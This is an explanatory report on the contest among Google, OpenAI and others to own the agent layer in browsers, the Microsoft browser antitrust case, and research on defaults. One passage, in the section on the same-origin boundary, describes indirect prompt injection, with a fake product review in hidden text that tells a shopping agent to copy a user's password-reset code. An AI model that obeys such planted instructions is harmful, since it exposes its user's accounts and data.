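# Competition to own the agent layer in web browsers and its effect on safety standards

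## What is the agent layer, and who is competing for it?

Since 2025, browser makers and AI companies have built agents into web browsers. These programs read pages, click, fill in forms and buy things on a user's behalf. The agent layer is the software between a user and websites that interprets the user's request and carries it out. Google, whose Chrome browser accounts for about two thirds of web use, now supplies an agent inside Chrome and competes with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Perplexity and several smaller firms. An agent in a browser can use the accounts its user has logged in to, which makes it useful but also makes a security failure damaging.

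### Browsers, engines and Chromium

A browser fetches a web page's files from a server, and its browser engine turns them into a page the user can see and click. There are dozens of browsers but only three major engines. Digital Matters' *Browser Engines in 2026* (2026) lists them as Blink, which Google develops for Chrome; Gecko, which Mozilla develops for Firefox; and WebKit, which Apple's Safari uses. Microsoft Edge, Brave, Opera, Vivaldi, Dia and Samsung Internet all run on Blink.

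Any company may take Chromium, the open-source project that supplies most of Chrome's code, change it and ship the result under its own name. A new firm can therefore release a full browser without writing an engine, but it then depends on code that comes mostly from Google. Chromium does not include the AI model behind an agent, so each vendor has to supply its own.

Many browsers now have an AI assistant that summarises a page or answers questions about it. An agentic browser has built-in AI that can also navigate, click, type and complete tasks on websites. Google charges for the agent but not the assistant.

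### One shirt, from request to purchase

Suppose a user has a photo of a shirt and types a request into a panel beside the page to find a similar one in blue, size medium, for under $40, and order it. The agent layer sends the photo and the request to a large language model, a program that can interpret text and images and write instructions in reply. The model identifies what the photo shows and picks a first step, such as a search. The browser performs that step and sends the resulting page back to the model, which picks the next step. This repeats until the job is done or the agent gets stuck.

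The model usually receives the page's underlying structure, which lists every heading, button and text box, and often a screenshot too. This includes a lot that the shop's staff did not write, such as customer reviews, adverts and a marketplace seller's description of the shirt. The agent opens a few shops, compares prices, selects the size, puts the shirt in the basket and perhaps tries a discount code. If the shop requires a login, the agent needs a password or a session that is already open. At the checkout it needs an address and a card, and the browser may well have stored both.

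Google's agent, auto browse, works in roughly this way. Google launched it in January 2026 with a post by Tabriz, *The new era of browsing*, which describes an agent that identifies the items in a photo, searches for similar ones and adds them to a cart while keeping to a budget. With the user's permission, it signs in through Google Password Manager. One of Google's sample prompts, reproduced by 9to5Google (2026), sets a $75 limit for shopping on the craft marketplace Etsy. Google designed auto browse to pause before steps such as a purchase or a social media post, and either ask for confirmation or have the user finish the task. The user should therefore still decide whether to spend the money, but all the earlier choices, including which shops to open and which shirts to pass over, are left to the model.

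OpenAI set different limits for ChatGPT Atlas, the browser it launched in October 2025. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or access other apps and files on the computer. On sensitive sites such as banks, the agent paused to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run it in a logged-out mode, which kept it away from their accounts but made it less useful for tasks such as shopping.

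### The boundary that an agent crosses

Browsers tell sites apart by origin, which combines the scheme (such as https), the host (the site's domain name) and the port (a number that identifies the connection point on the server). Under a rule called the same-origin policy, browsers stop one site's code from reading another site's data. For example, a shop's page cannot read the email open in the next tab, even if the user is logged in to both.

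An agent crosses the boundary between websites as part of its job. If the user asks for the same size as last time, the agent may look up an old order confirmation in the user's email and enter the size on the shop's site. The same-origin policy was designed to restrict websites' code, not the user, and the agent acts with the user's access.

Indirect prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in content an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. A language model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one body of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions it should follow. An attacker could post a fake review of the shirt, in white text on a white background, telling the agent to open the user's email and copy a password-reset code into a form. When OpenAI launched Atlas, it warned that hidden instructions in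 a page or an email could lead to stolen data or to actions the user never intended, and that its safeguards "will not stop every attack that emerges". Google has added its own defences to Chrome.

### What the owner of the layer gains

The most immediate gain is access to the user's context. A rival that starts without the user's email, calendar and browsing history has to persuade the user to hand them over. Gemini in Chrome, Google's built-in assistant, can connect to Gmail, Calendar, YouTube, Maps, Google Shopping and Google Flights. In Tabriz's example, Gemini helps a user who is travelling to a conference by finding the old email with the event details, checking flights, and later drafting a message to tell colleagues the arrival time. Atlas had a comparable feature in "browser memories", an optional record of what the user had looked at, so users could ask for a summary of all the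 job postings from last week. *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) describes auto browse as a cloud-based tool, so some of this material has to leave the user's computer.

The company that owns the agent layer also gains the user's permission to act for them. Someone who has let one agent use their password manager, and has got used to its confirmation prompts, has little reason to repeat the process with a second. This probably makes users less likely to switch agents than they ever were to switch search engines, though nobody has yet measured the effect for agents.

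The firm that controls the agent can also influence which shop or service gets the business. A person who delegates a search for a shirt may see a single full basket instead of a page of results to choose from. The order in which an agent opens shops is therefore worth money to the shops, and the firm could favour its own services or its partners. Google's ability to do this is not evidence that it does. But Google has begun to shape how agents buy from shops. It developed the Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard for purchases by agents, with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair and Target, and Chrome is to support it. A shop that adopts the protocol will presumably be easier for an agent to buy from.

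How much of this turns into market power depends on bundling, defaults and multi-homing. Bundling means supplying one product together with another, whether or not the buyer can refuse or remove it. A default is the option a user gets without choosing, such as the browser that opens when someone taps a link on a new phone. Multi-homing means using competing products side by side, such as both Chrome and Firefox, or two agents in one browser. Bundling harms rivals less when multi-homing is easy.

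### Chrome's share, and the terms of its agent

StatCounter, a firm that counts page views on a large sample of websites, put Chrome at 65.6% of worldwide browsing in September 2026.

| StatCounter, September 2026 | All devices | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 65.6% | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Safari | 18.7% | 7.7% | 26.3% |
| Edge | 6.3% | 14.6% | – |
| Firefox | 2.9% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Samsung Internet | 2.5% | – | 3.6% |
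| Opera | 1.6% | 2.1% | 1.2% |

Other methods give different figures for Chrome's share. In July the network company Cloudflare put it at 68%, while visits to Wikipedia and its sister sites put it at only 54%. "About two thirds" is a safe estimate, but the monthly changes are less reliable than the levels and don't establish a trend. According to Neowin's *Google Chrome continues crushing other browsers, reaches new all-time high*, Chrome held a record 71.86% of the desktop on 1 October 2025. The latest figure is six points lower, a drop that coincides with the first year of agentic browsers. But Edge and Safari were the browsers that gained as Chrome fell in September, and Cubbins (2026), in *Edge and Safari surge on desktop as Chrome slides*, raised the possibility of a measurement fault. Chrome then recovered some ground in October, as Cubbins reported in *Fresh stats reveal Chrome bouncing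 back in desktop browser market share* (2026).

The new AI browsers do not appear in these tables. All browsers outside the top six together account for about 2.5% of use, and that figure may undercount the AI browsers because a browser built on Chromium can identify itself to websites as Chrome.

Google put Gemini into desktop Chrome in September 2025, at first for people in the US who used the browser in English. That version could discuss a page but not operate it. Auto browse followed as a preview on 28 January 2026 for US subscribers to AI Pro and AI Ultra, Google's more expensive AI plans, with a daily limit on how much the agent could do. In Bloomberg Law's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026), Charmaine D'Silva, a director of product at Google, gives the example of a family trip, for which the agent opens different airline and hotel sites and compares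 their prices.

Google has since expanded Gemini in Chrome steadily but piecemeal. On 18 August 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (Sood, 2026) reported that the assistant was reaching Android users across the US, with auto browse for Pro and Ultra subscribers only. (McNeal dates auto browse on Android to May, so some subscribers may have had it before the general release.) In October, Google brought the assistant to Android phones in India and auto browse to desktops there, according to *Google expands Gemini in Chrome to Android in India* (Cubbins, 2026). On 3 December, Jacob Bank, a vice president of product at Google, announced that subscribers to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the US and India could also use auto browse. The plan costs $4.99 a month, according to *Google libera navegação automática do Chrome em plano mais barato do Gemini* (Fraga, 2026).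 Google sells AI Plus in more than 160 countries and territories, but subscribers outside the US and India still do not get auto browse.

Arguments about bundling often overlook the gap between Chrome's reach and that of Google's agent. The assistant is free, but the agent that clicks and buys still requires a subscription. In a notice to customers of its Workspace office software, Google (2026) opened the assistant to them in the US and to adults with a personal Google account, and named no paid plan as a condition for personal accounts. Chrome accounts for two thirds of web use, but far fewer people can use the agent.

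The free assistant still matters to the contest because it puts a Gemini button at the top of the window, where users learn to ask for things. They can then pay to upgrade to an agent that acts, without installing anything new. The entry price has also fallen within a year of launch. If Google makes the agent free, as the browser has always been, the agent could reach nearly everyone who uses Chrome.

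### The rise and closure of ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI made the most prominent attempt to win the agent layer with a separate browser. On 21 October 2025 it launched Atlas, a browser built on Chromium code with OpenAI's ChatGPT in a sidebar. Earlier, an OpenAI executive had said the company would be interested in buying Chrome if a court forced Google to sell it, which no court has done.

Atlas was available worldwide to free and paying ChatGPT users, but only on macOS. As with Chrome, only paying users got an agent that could act for them, with "agent mode" offered as a preview to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers. New users signed in and imported bookmarks, saved passwords and history from their old browser, which made switching easier. OpenAI presented the launch as a step toward a future in which agents handle most web use. It also said that versions for Windows, iOS and Android were coming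 soon, but none of them appeared.

Over the following months OpenAI added features that people expect from a browser. Vertical tabs and the option of Google as the default search engine came in November, and tab groups came in January. OpenAI also tried to get users to make Atlas their default browser. Its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, a help page from after the closure, refers to a "default browser promotion" that gave users higher usage limits for up to seven days, apparently as a reward for doing so.

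In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would combine Atlas, the ChatGPT desktop app and its coding agent Codex in a single program. OpenAI's closing notice, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, set out a wind-down from a planned announcement on 9 July to a shutdown on 9 August. Atlas shut down on schedule, less than ten months after its launch.

OpenAI split the browser's functions between its new ChatGPT desktop app and a ChatGPT extension or sidebar for Chrome, the browser it had set out to replace. The app took over the heavier agent work involving several tabs, downloads and account logins, while the extension or sidebar offered help during ordinary browsing. Users had to export their bookmarks and import them into another browser themselves, and the step-by-step instructions were for Chrome. The later help page referred users with an exported password file to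 the import instructions for Google Password Manager.

The closure of Atlas does not quite show that nobody can compete with an agent that comes with the browser, since Atlas never reached Windows or phones and most people could not have installed it. OpenAI described the closure as a consolidation of its products and gave no user numbers in its notice, so low demand is a guess, though a reasonable one. A firm that ships its own browser also has to maintain its security for as long as people use it, whereas a firm that ships an extension leaves the browser's share of that work to the browser's maker. OpenAI told users to leave Atlas before the deadline because browsers need continuous security maintenance and a discontinued one may stop getting it.

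### The other contenders

Perplexity, an AI search company, launched its agentic browser Comet in July 2025 and opened it to everyone that October. Microsoft has built its Copilot assistant into Edge, which comes with Windows and ranks second among desktop browsers. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is an extension that lets the company's Claude model act inside Google's browser. Opera released Neon, a separate agentic browser for subscribers, in 2025, but its business still depends on its ordinary browsers, for which it claims 100 million monthly desktop users (Belfiore, 2026, *Opera passe la barre des 100 millions d'utilisateurs sur bureau*). Atlassian, a workplace software firm, agreed in September 2025 to buy The Browser Company, which makes Dia.

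Firefox is more neutral and lets users choose a sidebar chatbot from several suppliers, with options including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. Its desktop share rose from 4.26% in November 2025 to 5.64% a year later, according to *Latest desktop browser stats suggest Firefox is losing steam* (Cubbins, 2026), though nothing links the rise to its handling of AI. Apple, whose Safari is the second-largest browser, agreed with Google in January 2026 to base the next generation of its own AI models on Gemini. The two companies named Siri as one of the products that would benefit and did not mention an agent for Safari.

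Few of these firms are independent of Google. Edge, Comet, Neon and Dia run on its browser engine. Claude in Chrome and the ChatGPT extension run inside Chrome and can do only what its rules for extensions permit. These extensions also act as a check on Google, because Chrome users can easily try a competitor's agent without giving up Chrome, but only as long as Google allows the extensions on reasonable terms.

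Google writes most of the engine, distributes the browser, sets the rules for extensions and sells its own agent. Each of these roles gives it some influence over how an agent handles a hidden instruction, a stored password or a purchase. Rivals, courts, regulators and standards bodies may also have influence. It is not yet settled whether the company that distributes the agent also sets the level of safety, both for its own users and for other companies' users.

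## What did the Microsoft case decide about bundling a browser?

Google is building a new way of using the web into a product most people already have, as Microsoft did in the second half of the 1990s. Microsoft supplied its browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows, which held more than 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs. Internet Explorer displaced the browser from Netscape, which had led the market. The main legal ruling on how Microsoft did this is the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001). The court held Microsoft liable for the steps it took to stop PC makers and users from removing Internet Explorer or promoting a rival, but not for including the browser with Windows or giving it away. The court left open whether the bundle itself was an illegal tie, and the government then dropped that claim.

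### Why a browser threatened Windows

Netscape released its browser, Navigator, in December 1994. Three-quarters of internet users had adopted it within four months, according to *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (2026), by Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, economists at the consulting firm Bates White. Microsoft did not take the browser seriously until May 1995, when its co-founder, Bill Gates, wrote a memo called "The Internet Tidal Wave".

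Microsoft made its money from Windows and was interested in browsers mainly to protect that business. Programs use an operating system's ready-made routines, such as one that draws a box on the screen, through application programming interfaces, or APIs. Each operating system has different APIs, so a developer must spend money reworking a Windows program to sell it to users of another system. Most developers therefore wrote for the system with the most users, and most users bought the system with the most programs. Windows had more than 70,000 programs. This loop, which the court called the "applications barrier to entry", protected Windows even from a better competitor.

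Navigator could have broken the loop. It was middleware, software that runs on top of an operating system and offers its own APIs, and Netscape had written versions for several operating systems. A program that relied only on Navigator's APIs would run on any computer with Navigator. If enough developers wrote such programs, buyers could choose an operating system on quality and price alone.

The trial judge found that no middleware could yet support popular applications by itself, or would do so soon. Developers would not write for Navigator unless it had enough users, so Microsoft could remove the threat by taking those users away, even if Internet Explorer never made money.

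### A contest over distribution

Microsoft gave Internet Explorer away. Version 3, released in 1996, was still slightly inferior to Navigator, according to Chan and colleagues. Microsoft could fund the browser from its Windows profits, while Netscape had to earn back its development costs from browser software. Gates said at the time, "Our business model works even if all Internet software is free."

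Microsoft also targeted the two cheapest ways to get a browser to users. PC makers could install one before selling the machine, and internet access providers could include one with their sign-up software.

Every PC maker needed a Windows licence. Microsoft's terms forbade them to remove desktop icons, folders or Start menu entries, to change what appeared when a customer first switched on the PC, or to alter the desktop in other ways. A PC maker could still add Navigator, but only alongside Internet Explorer. This cost money because the PC maker had to test a second product and train staff to support it, and novices who saw two browser icons might phone to ask which one to use. PC makers disliked the terms. Hewlett-Packard told Microsoft in March 1997 that 33% of HP's support calls came from faults in Microsoft's product or confusion about it, and that HP would have chosen another supplier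 if there had been one.

Microsoft signed exclusive deals with fourteen of the top fifteen internet access providers in North America. It gave them a place on the Windows desktop if they promoted Internet Explorer and kept Navigator to a small share of the browser software they shipped, typically 25%. AOL, which had a large share of all subscribers, agreed to a limit of 15%. Microsoft also offered providers a bounty for each customer they signed up with Internet Explorer, and it gave software firms early versions of Windows and technical help if they made Internet Explorer the default in their own programs. This left Netscape with slower and more expensive ways to distribute Navigator, such as mailing disks to people or asking them to download it.

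In his 1999 findings of fact, the trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, recorded that Navigator's share of browser use fell from above 80% in January 1996 to 55% in November 1997, while Internet Explorer's rose from about 5% to 36%. AOL agreed to buy Netscape in November 1998. Internet Explorer then led the market until Chrome overtook it around 2012, and for much of that time it was a favourite target of attackers.

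These figures do not separate the effect of Microsoft's restrictions from the effect of its browser being free and improving. The courts had to make that distinction for each practice.

### The ruling on monopoly maintenance

The US government and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998. Judge Jackson ruled against the company in April 2000 and ordered its break-up two months later. On appeal, seven judges upheld part of the ruling and cancelled the break-up. They also sent the case to a different judge because Jackson had given secret interviews to reporters while it was pending.

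The part of the ruling that survived appeal rested on section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. Having a monopoly is legal, but a firm breaks section 2 if it gains or keeps monopoly power by shutting out competitors instead of offering something better. For each practice, the government first had to show harm to competition as a whole, not just to Netscape. If Microsoft then offered a justification, the government had to rebut it or show that the harm outweighed the benefit.

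| What Microsoft did | Ruling under section 2 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gave Internet Explorer away and paid access providers to sign up users | Lawful | Even a monopolist may offer an attractive price |
| Barred PC makers from removing icons, changing the first start-up or promoting rivals on the desktop | Unlawful | It closed a cheap route to users without a valid justification |
| Barred PC makers from automatically launching another interface in place of the Windows desktop | Lawful | The substitution would drastically alter a copyrighted work |
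| Made exclusive deals with access providers | Unlawful | Microsoft's only explanation was that it wanted to keep developers on Windows |
| Took Internet Explorer off the list of removable programs | Unlawful | Microsoft offered no justification |
| Put browser code and system code in the same files | Unlawful | Microsoft offered no justification |
| Overrode the user's default browser in some situations | No liability | The government did not rebut Microsoft's technical reasons |

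Microsoft defended the licences mainly by arguing that it could use its copyright as it pleased. The judges said this bordered on frivolous, and compared it to claiming that nobody can be liable for how they use their own baseball bat. Microsoft also argued that Netscape could still reach users by other means, but the judges rejected this because Microsoft had closed off the cost-efficient ones. By this reasoning, a browser maker could not excuse similar restrictions on a rival agent just by showing that users can still download it somewhere.

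Microsoft had a better argument about cause and effect, because nobody had proved that Navigator would have grown into a serious competitor to Windows. The judges agreed that nobody could know, but held that the government did not need to prove it. It was enough that excluding young competitors could reasonably help a firm keep its monopoly, and that Navigator was such a threat when Microsoft acted. The court called its own test "edentulous", or toothless. It added that breaking up the company would require clearer evidence of cause and effect than ordering it to stop the conduct.

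The government lost outright on its separate claim that Microsoft had tried to monopolise browsers, because it had not defined a browser market or shown that new entrants would face significant barriers. The court saw no proof that users' reluctance to switch browsers was stronger than the habit that keeps people buying one brand of cereal.

Microsoft was therefore liable for protecting its Windows monopoly, not for taking over the browser market. Anyone who brought a similar case against Google over the agent in Chrome would have to either argue that Google uses the agent to protect a monopoly it already has, or define a market for agents and prove that this market has high barriers to entry. The second would be hard because so many firms have launched agents in the past two years.

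### Three design decisions, and the one that escaped

American courts are reluctant to treat product design as an antitrust offence, because fear of liability could deter useful changes. The appeal judges repeated this concern, then examined three of Microsoft's decisions about how to build Internet Explorer into Windows.

Windows 95 listed Internet Explorer in its Add/Remove Programs utility, but Microsoft took it off the list in Windows 98. Microsoft also put browsing code in the same files as operating system code, so that deleting those files would cripple Windows. Both decisions made it harder for PC makers to ship Navigator alone, without making Internet Explorer more attractive to use. Microsoft denied mixing the code, but experts disagreed about this at trial, and the appeal judges let stand Jackson's finding that it had. Microsoft described the benefits of integration in general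 terms but gave no specific reason for either decision, and the court held both unlawful.

The court did not hold Microsoft liable for overriding the user's default browser. In some situations, Windows 98 opened Internet Explorer even though the user had chosen another browser. The court agreed that this reduced the use of competing browsers and helped protect Microsoft's monopoly, but Microsoft had concrete reasons for it. The Windows help system and Windows Update relied on ActiveX controls, Microsoft software components that Navigator did not support. Opening Navigator would also have prevented users from moving from files on the computer to a web page in the same window. Microsoft maintained that the override affected only "a few" of nearly 30 ways to reach the internet.

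The government did not rebut Microsoft's technical reasons for the override on appeal, so Microsoft escaped liability for it. The judges did not endorse the override, and said the government could try again to rebut those reasons if it pursued its tying claim. Still, Microsoft won on the one design decision for which it had a detailed technical explanation. A browser maker that refused to let a competing agent use saved passwords would presumably have a detailed security explanation, and some of it would probably be true. A plaintiff would need engineers who could identify the parts that were false.

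### Why the court would not ban the tie outright

The remaining claim was about tying, which means making the sale of one product conditional on taking a second, separate product. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers unreasonable restraints of trade, treats some ties as illegal "per se". In a per se case the court presumes harm and does not weigh the benefits. The plaintiff has to prove four things:

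- The two goods are separate products.
- The seller has market power in the first product.
- Buyers have no choice but to take the second product from the same seller.
- The tie shuts competitors out of a substantial volume of commerce.

Jackson had found a per se violation. On appeal most of the argument was about whether Windows and a browser were separate products.

The test for whether two products are separate came from *Jefferson Parish*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about a hospital that made surgical patients use one group of anaesthetists. The Court asked whether enough people wanted to choose an anaesthetist separately. It held that surgery and anaesthesia were separate services, even though surgery is not much use without anaesthesia. Patients and surgeons often asked for particular anaesthetists, and in other markets only 27% of anaesthetists had financial ties to hospitals. Under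 the same test, browsers would probably count as separate from Windows, since Microsoft did not dispute that many people wanted a different browser.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit thought this test would give wrong results for newly integrated products, because it relies on what people bought before the integration. The first carmaker to build in a starter motor could have failed it, because drivers were still buying starter motors separately. Nearly every other operating system maker also bundled a browser, including firms with no market power, which suggested that customers benefited. Bundling also helped developers, who could rely on a browser's APIs without supplying their own if every copy of Windows included them.

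The judges did not know whether the benefits of bundling outweighed the harm, and they wanted evidence before they condemned a whole class of behaviour. They sent the claim back to the trial court to decide under the rule of reason, which requires a plaintiff to prove that the harm to competition outweighs the benefits.

The judges limited this holding to software that serves as a platform for other firms' programs. Chrome plausibly qualifies because it runs web applications and other companies' extensions, and Google could then defend a bundled agent by pointing to its benefits. The judges also found that the benefit to developers justified selling Windows and the browser together at one price much better than it justified using contracts or code to stop people from removing the browser.

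If the government pursued the tying claim, it could not use any theory of harm that depended on a precise definition of the browser market, because it had already failed to provide one. It would also have to establish whether Microsoft charged more for Windows because of the browser, and Jackson's findings seemed to conflict on that point. The government dropped the claim on 6 September 2001. The U.S. Department of Justice said in *Justice Department Informs Microsoft of Plans for Further Proceedings* (2001) that further proceedings would only delay relief for consumers. It also abandoned the break-up that day. No court in the case weighed the costs and benefits of tying Internet Explorer to Windows.

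### The 2002 settlement and its security exception

Microsoft had already begun to give way. In July 2001 it promised PC makers more freedom to set up the Windows desktop, according to CNNMoney's *Microsoft case in brief* (2001). The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia later recounted that the Justice Department and Microsoft filed a proposed settlement on 6 November, though some of the states continued their own case. A year later the judge approved the terms in the court's *Final Judgment* (2002), in which Microsoft admitted no wrongdoing.

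Under the judgment, PC makers could install competing middleware, display its icons and have it start automatically where Microsoft's equivalent would have. Microsoft could not retaliate against them, and it had to disclose the APIs that its own middleware used to work with Windows so that competitors could use them too.

Section III.H required Microsoft to let users and PC makers remove access to Internet Explorer and its other middleware, including its media player, email and messaging programs. "Access" meant icons, menu entries and automatic launches. The code could stay on the machine, even though the appeal court had condemned the way Microsoft mixed it into Windows. Users and PC makers could also choose a competing product to open wherever Windows would otherwise have opened Microsoft's in its own window. Windows could not prompt the user to undo the PC maker's arrangement of icons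 until 14 days after a new PC was first switched on.

Windows could still open Microsoft's product when connecting to a Microsoft server for something other than general browsing, or when a competing product failed to meet a reasonable technical requirement, such as the ability to run a particular ActiveX control. The court had accepted similar reasons for allowing the default override. As a safeguard, the judgment required Microsoft to explain its technical reasons promptly to any software firm that asked.

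Under the security exception in Section III.J, Microsoft did not have to disclose parts of APIs, documentation or communications protocols if doing so would make particular installations of certain protective systems less secure. These were systems that encrypt data, authenticate users, block viruses, prevent piracy, or manage software licences and digital rights. The exception extended to things such as keys and authorisation tokens. Before licensing security-related APIs, Microsoft could also require an applicant to have a clean record on piracy and a reasonable business need, meet Microsoft's standards for the "authenticity and viability of its business", and pay for outside testing of its program by a tester Microsoft approved.

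*Microsoft Gets Away With One*, a column in the trade magazine eWeek, criticized the viability condition. It argued that Microsoft could withhold information from a small competitor until the competitor had grown large, which might never happen without that information. The column conceded that the clause covered only security and similar technologies. Microsoft also did not have the final say, because the judgment required the standards to be reasonable and objective and created a three-person technical committee with access to Microsoft's source code.

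On its face, the exception was narrow: it limited what Microsoft had to disclose and license, but Microsoft still had to let users hide or replace its browser. Applied to agents, the same wording would cover much more. Authentication was a side issue for a browser maker in 2002, but an agent that shops or books travel for its user depends on logins, saved passwords and session tokens (data that identifies a logged-in user to a website). If a future order required Google to open Chrome to rival agents and copied III.J, the exception could cover much of what those rivals wanted. Without the exception, the order could force Google to share credentials with agents that do not protect them.

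The judgment was to last five years, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia modified it in 2006 and again in 2009, well past the original term (*Second Modified Final Judgment*, 2009).

### The European browser ballot

In January 2009 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, provisionally concluded that Microsoft had abused its dominance by tying Internet Explorer to Windows. Microsoft offered commitments, and in December the Commission made them binding until 2014. It closed the case without finding an infringement, so Europe did not produce a final ruling on the tie either.

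Under the commitments, Microsoft had to show a choice screen, often called the browser ballot, to Windows users in Europe who had Internet Explorer set as their default browser (Microsoft, 2009). The screen listed several browsers with links to install them, and users could install one alongside Internet Explorer or instead of it. Microsoft also promised that PC makers and users could make any browser the default and turn off access to Internet Explorer.

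The screen appeared in March 2010. By November, people had downloaded 84 million browsers through it, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2013). The Commission called this a great success, though a download does not show which browser someone went on to use.

Microsoft later left the browser choice screen out of the Windows 7 Service Pack 1 update, and about 15 million people in the EU did not see it between May 2011 and July 2012. The broadcaster RNZ's *Microsoft fined 561m euros* (2013) reported that Microsoft blamed a "technical error". The legal news service Out-Law reported that Microsoft told the Commission in December 2011 that the screen was still in use, when it had been missing for months.

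In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, its first fine for a breach of commitments of this kind. The law firm Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2013) put the fine at 1.02% of Microsoft's yearly turnover; the legal maximum was 10%. The screen that Microsoft had to build and ship failed for 14 months, in a product used by millions of people, before anyone documented the fault. This lapse is relevant to any remedy that depends on the dominant firm to build and ship such a screen.

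### How far the comparison with agents holds

Google could have a motive like Microsoft's. If people start asking agents for what they want, they may care less about which browser or search engine the agent uses, just as Navigator might have made them care less about Windows. But Google has not done to rival agents what Microsoft did to Navigator. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents both run in Chrome as extensions.

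Chan and colleagues see a similarity in how a newcomer surprised a large incumbent, which then used its distribution to catch up, but they also identify three differences. Their article is about generative AI in general, and mostly about chatbots, so each difference needs to be checked for browser agents.

Once Microsoft had written Internet Explorer, each additional copy cost almost nothing. Every AI request uses computing power and electricity, and an agent that plans, acts and corrects itself for hours uses far more than a chatbot. This weakens the parallel in one respect, because Google cannot give an agent to every Chrome user as cheaply as Microsoft gave away a browser. That probably helps explain why auto browse still requires a subscription.

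But the cost hurts Google's competitors more. Google designs its own AI chips, runs its own data centres and can pay for AI from its search profits. Anthropic and OpenAI buy much of their computing from outside suppliers, and two of the three largest cloud providers are their competitors Google and Microsoft. Chan and colleagues expect these costs to push the industry towards a few large providers. They stress that subsidies and integration can benefit consumers and are not unlawful in themselves, which is consistent with the 2001 ruling on free browsers. If Google made its agent free, OpenAI would be in much the same position as Netscape, because its product would have to cover its own costs while competing with one that did not.

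Most people in the 1990s used a single browser because browsers all did roughly the same job. AI products differ more, so someone might use several (known as multi-homing), such as ChatGPT for conversation and Claude for coding. The article concludes that a winner-take-all outcome is less likely in AI, and that built-in assistants such as Gemini are unlikely to lock people in, since anyone can open a competing chatbot in a browser.

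The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. The article cites a report that one in five AI users now uses more than one app, so four in five do not. The argument also depends on the browser being a neutral route to every provider, which is less true once the browser has its own agent. A chatbot in a tab is a website, so the same-origin policy stops it from accessing the user's email and shopping basket. An agent built into the browser works inside the logged-in session. To get the same access, a separate service has to persuade the user to connect each account, log in again somewhere else, or install an extension.

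So people may well use several chatbots for questions and still let only one agent act for them. Extensions are the main exception, because they can work in the same logged-in pages as Google's agent if Google permits it. Chan and colleagues do not discuss the logged-in session, but they warn that firms could lock in customers who adapt AI to their own work. They urge regulators to encourage interoperability and to watch for agents that favour their owner's services when making purchases.

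During the browser war, new browsers came out about once a year. New AI models come out much more often, and the researchers who know how to build them can change employers or start companies, as the former OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic did. A lead in model quality may therefore last only months, which makes it less likely that Google will have the best agent for long.

A lead in distribution lasts longer than a lead in model quality. Chrome has been the most used browser on PCs since about 2012, and Google can offer each new model through the same button. A competitor with a better model would still have to persuade people to install its software.

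Legal remedies are also less useful when an industry changes quickly. The appeal judges noted in 2001 that just over six years had passed since the first conduct in dispute, and that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". Litigation had taken only three of those years, which they considered fast for a case of its size. OpenAI closed its Atlas browser less than ten months after launching it.

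## How strongly do defaults decide which product people use?

Chrome's reach helps Google's agent only if people tend to use what comes with their browser, and in general they do. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled past experiments and found that making an option the default in a yes-or-no choice raised the share of people who took it by about 27 percentage points. But the effect varies widely, and in web search much of it seems to come from people never having tried a rival, which a choice screen does little to change. Nobody appears to have published a field experiment on default agents in browsers, so the closest evidence is on default search engines and default browsers.

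### Why people stay with a default

Some people know they would prefer another product but don't switch because finding the setting, installing the product and moving their data takes too much effort. If a choice screen did this work for them, they should switch at once. If the default changed, people who disliked the new one would either switch back straight away or decide that doing so wasn't worth the effort.

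Other users keep the default because they never think about changing it. A screen that interrupts them would help, but a simpler settings page would not, because they never open it. If the default changed, some would switch back over several weeks as they noticed, and some would never notice.

Users may also treat a default as a recommendation, assuming that whoever set it knew what was best. A neutral choice screen removes that recommendation, though listing the incumbent's product first might restore it. Users would see a new default as a recommendation too, unless they knew that a court had imposed it.

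Finally, people get into the habit of using one product and have little idea how good the others are, so they pick the one they know on a choice screen. They would probably have to use a rival for a while before they changed their minds.

### An example with 100 users

Suppose 100 people use a browser with a built-in agent, and 40 of them would prefer a rival's agent if they tried both. Only 10 of those 40 switch, and the other 30 stay with the built-in agent because it is the default. The number of those 30 who would switch if shown a choice screen depends on why they stayed.

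| Why the 30 stayed | Rival's users after a choice screen | Rival's users if it becomes the default |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 40 | 85 |
| Inattention | 40 | 85, after a slow decline from 100 |
| Implied endorsement | 40 if the screen is neutral, as few as 10 if it favours the built-in agent | 85 |
| Habit | 10 | 10 to 40 |

The figure of 85 assumes that people are as slow to leave the new default as they were to leave the old one. Of the 60 who prefer the built-in agent, a quarter go back to it and 45 stay with a product they like less. If people stay with a default only out of habit, all 60 go back, because they have not yet formed a habit of using the new one. The 30 who have never used the rival stay only if they use it long enough to find out they like it.

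These are pure cases that assume everyone sees the screen. If effort or inattention had held the 30 back, but only a third of the users saw the screen, the rival would go from 10 users to 20.

### The average effect and its spread

Jachimowicz and colleagues collected 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. The studies compared opt-out choices, in which people got an option unless they refused it, with opt-in choices, in which they had to ask for it. The choices included retirement saving, organ donation and consumer purchases. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, and the researchers found no sign that selective publication had inflated this effect.

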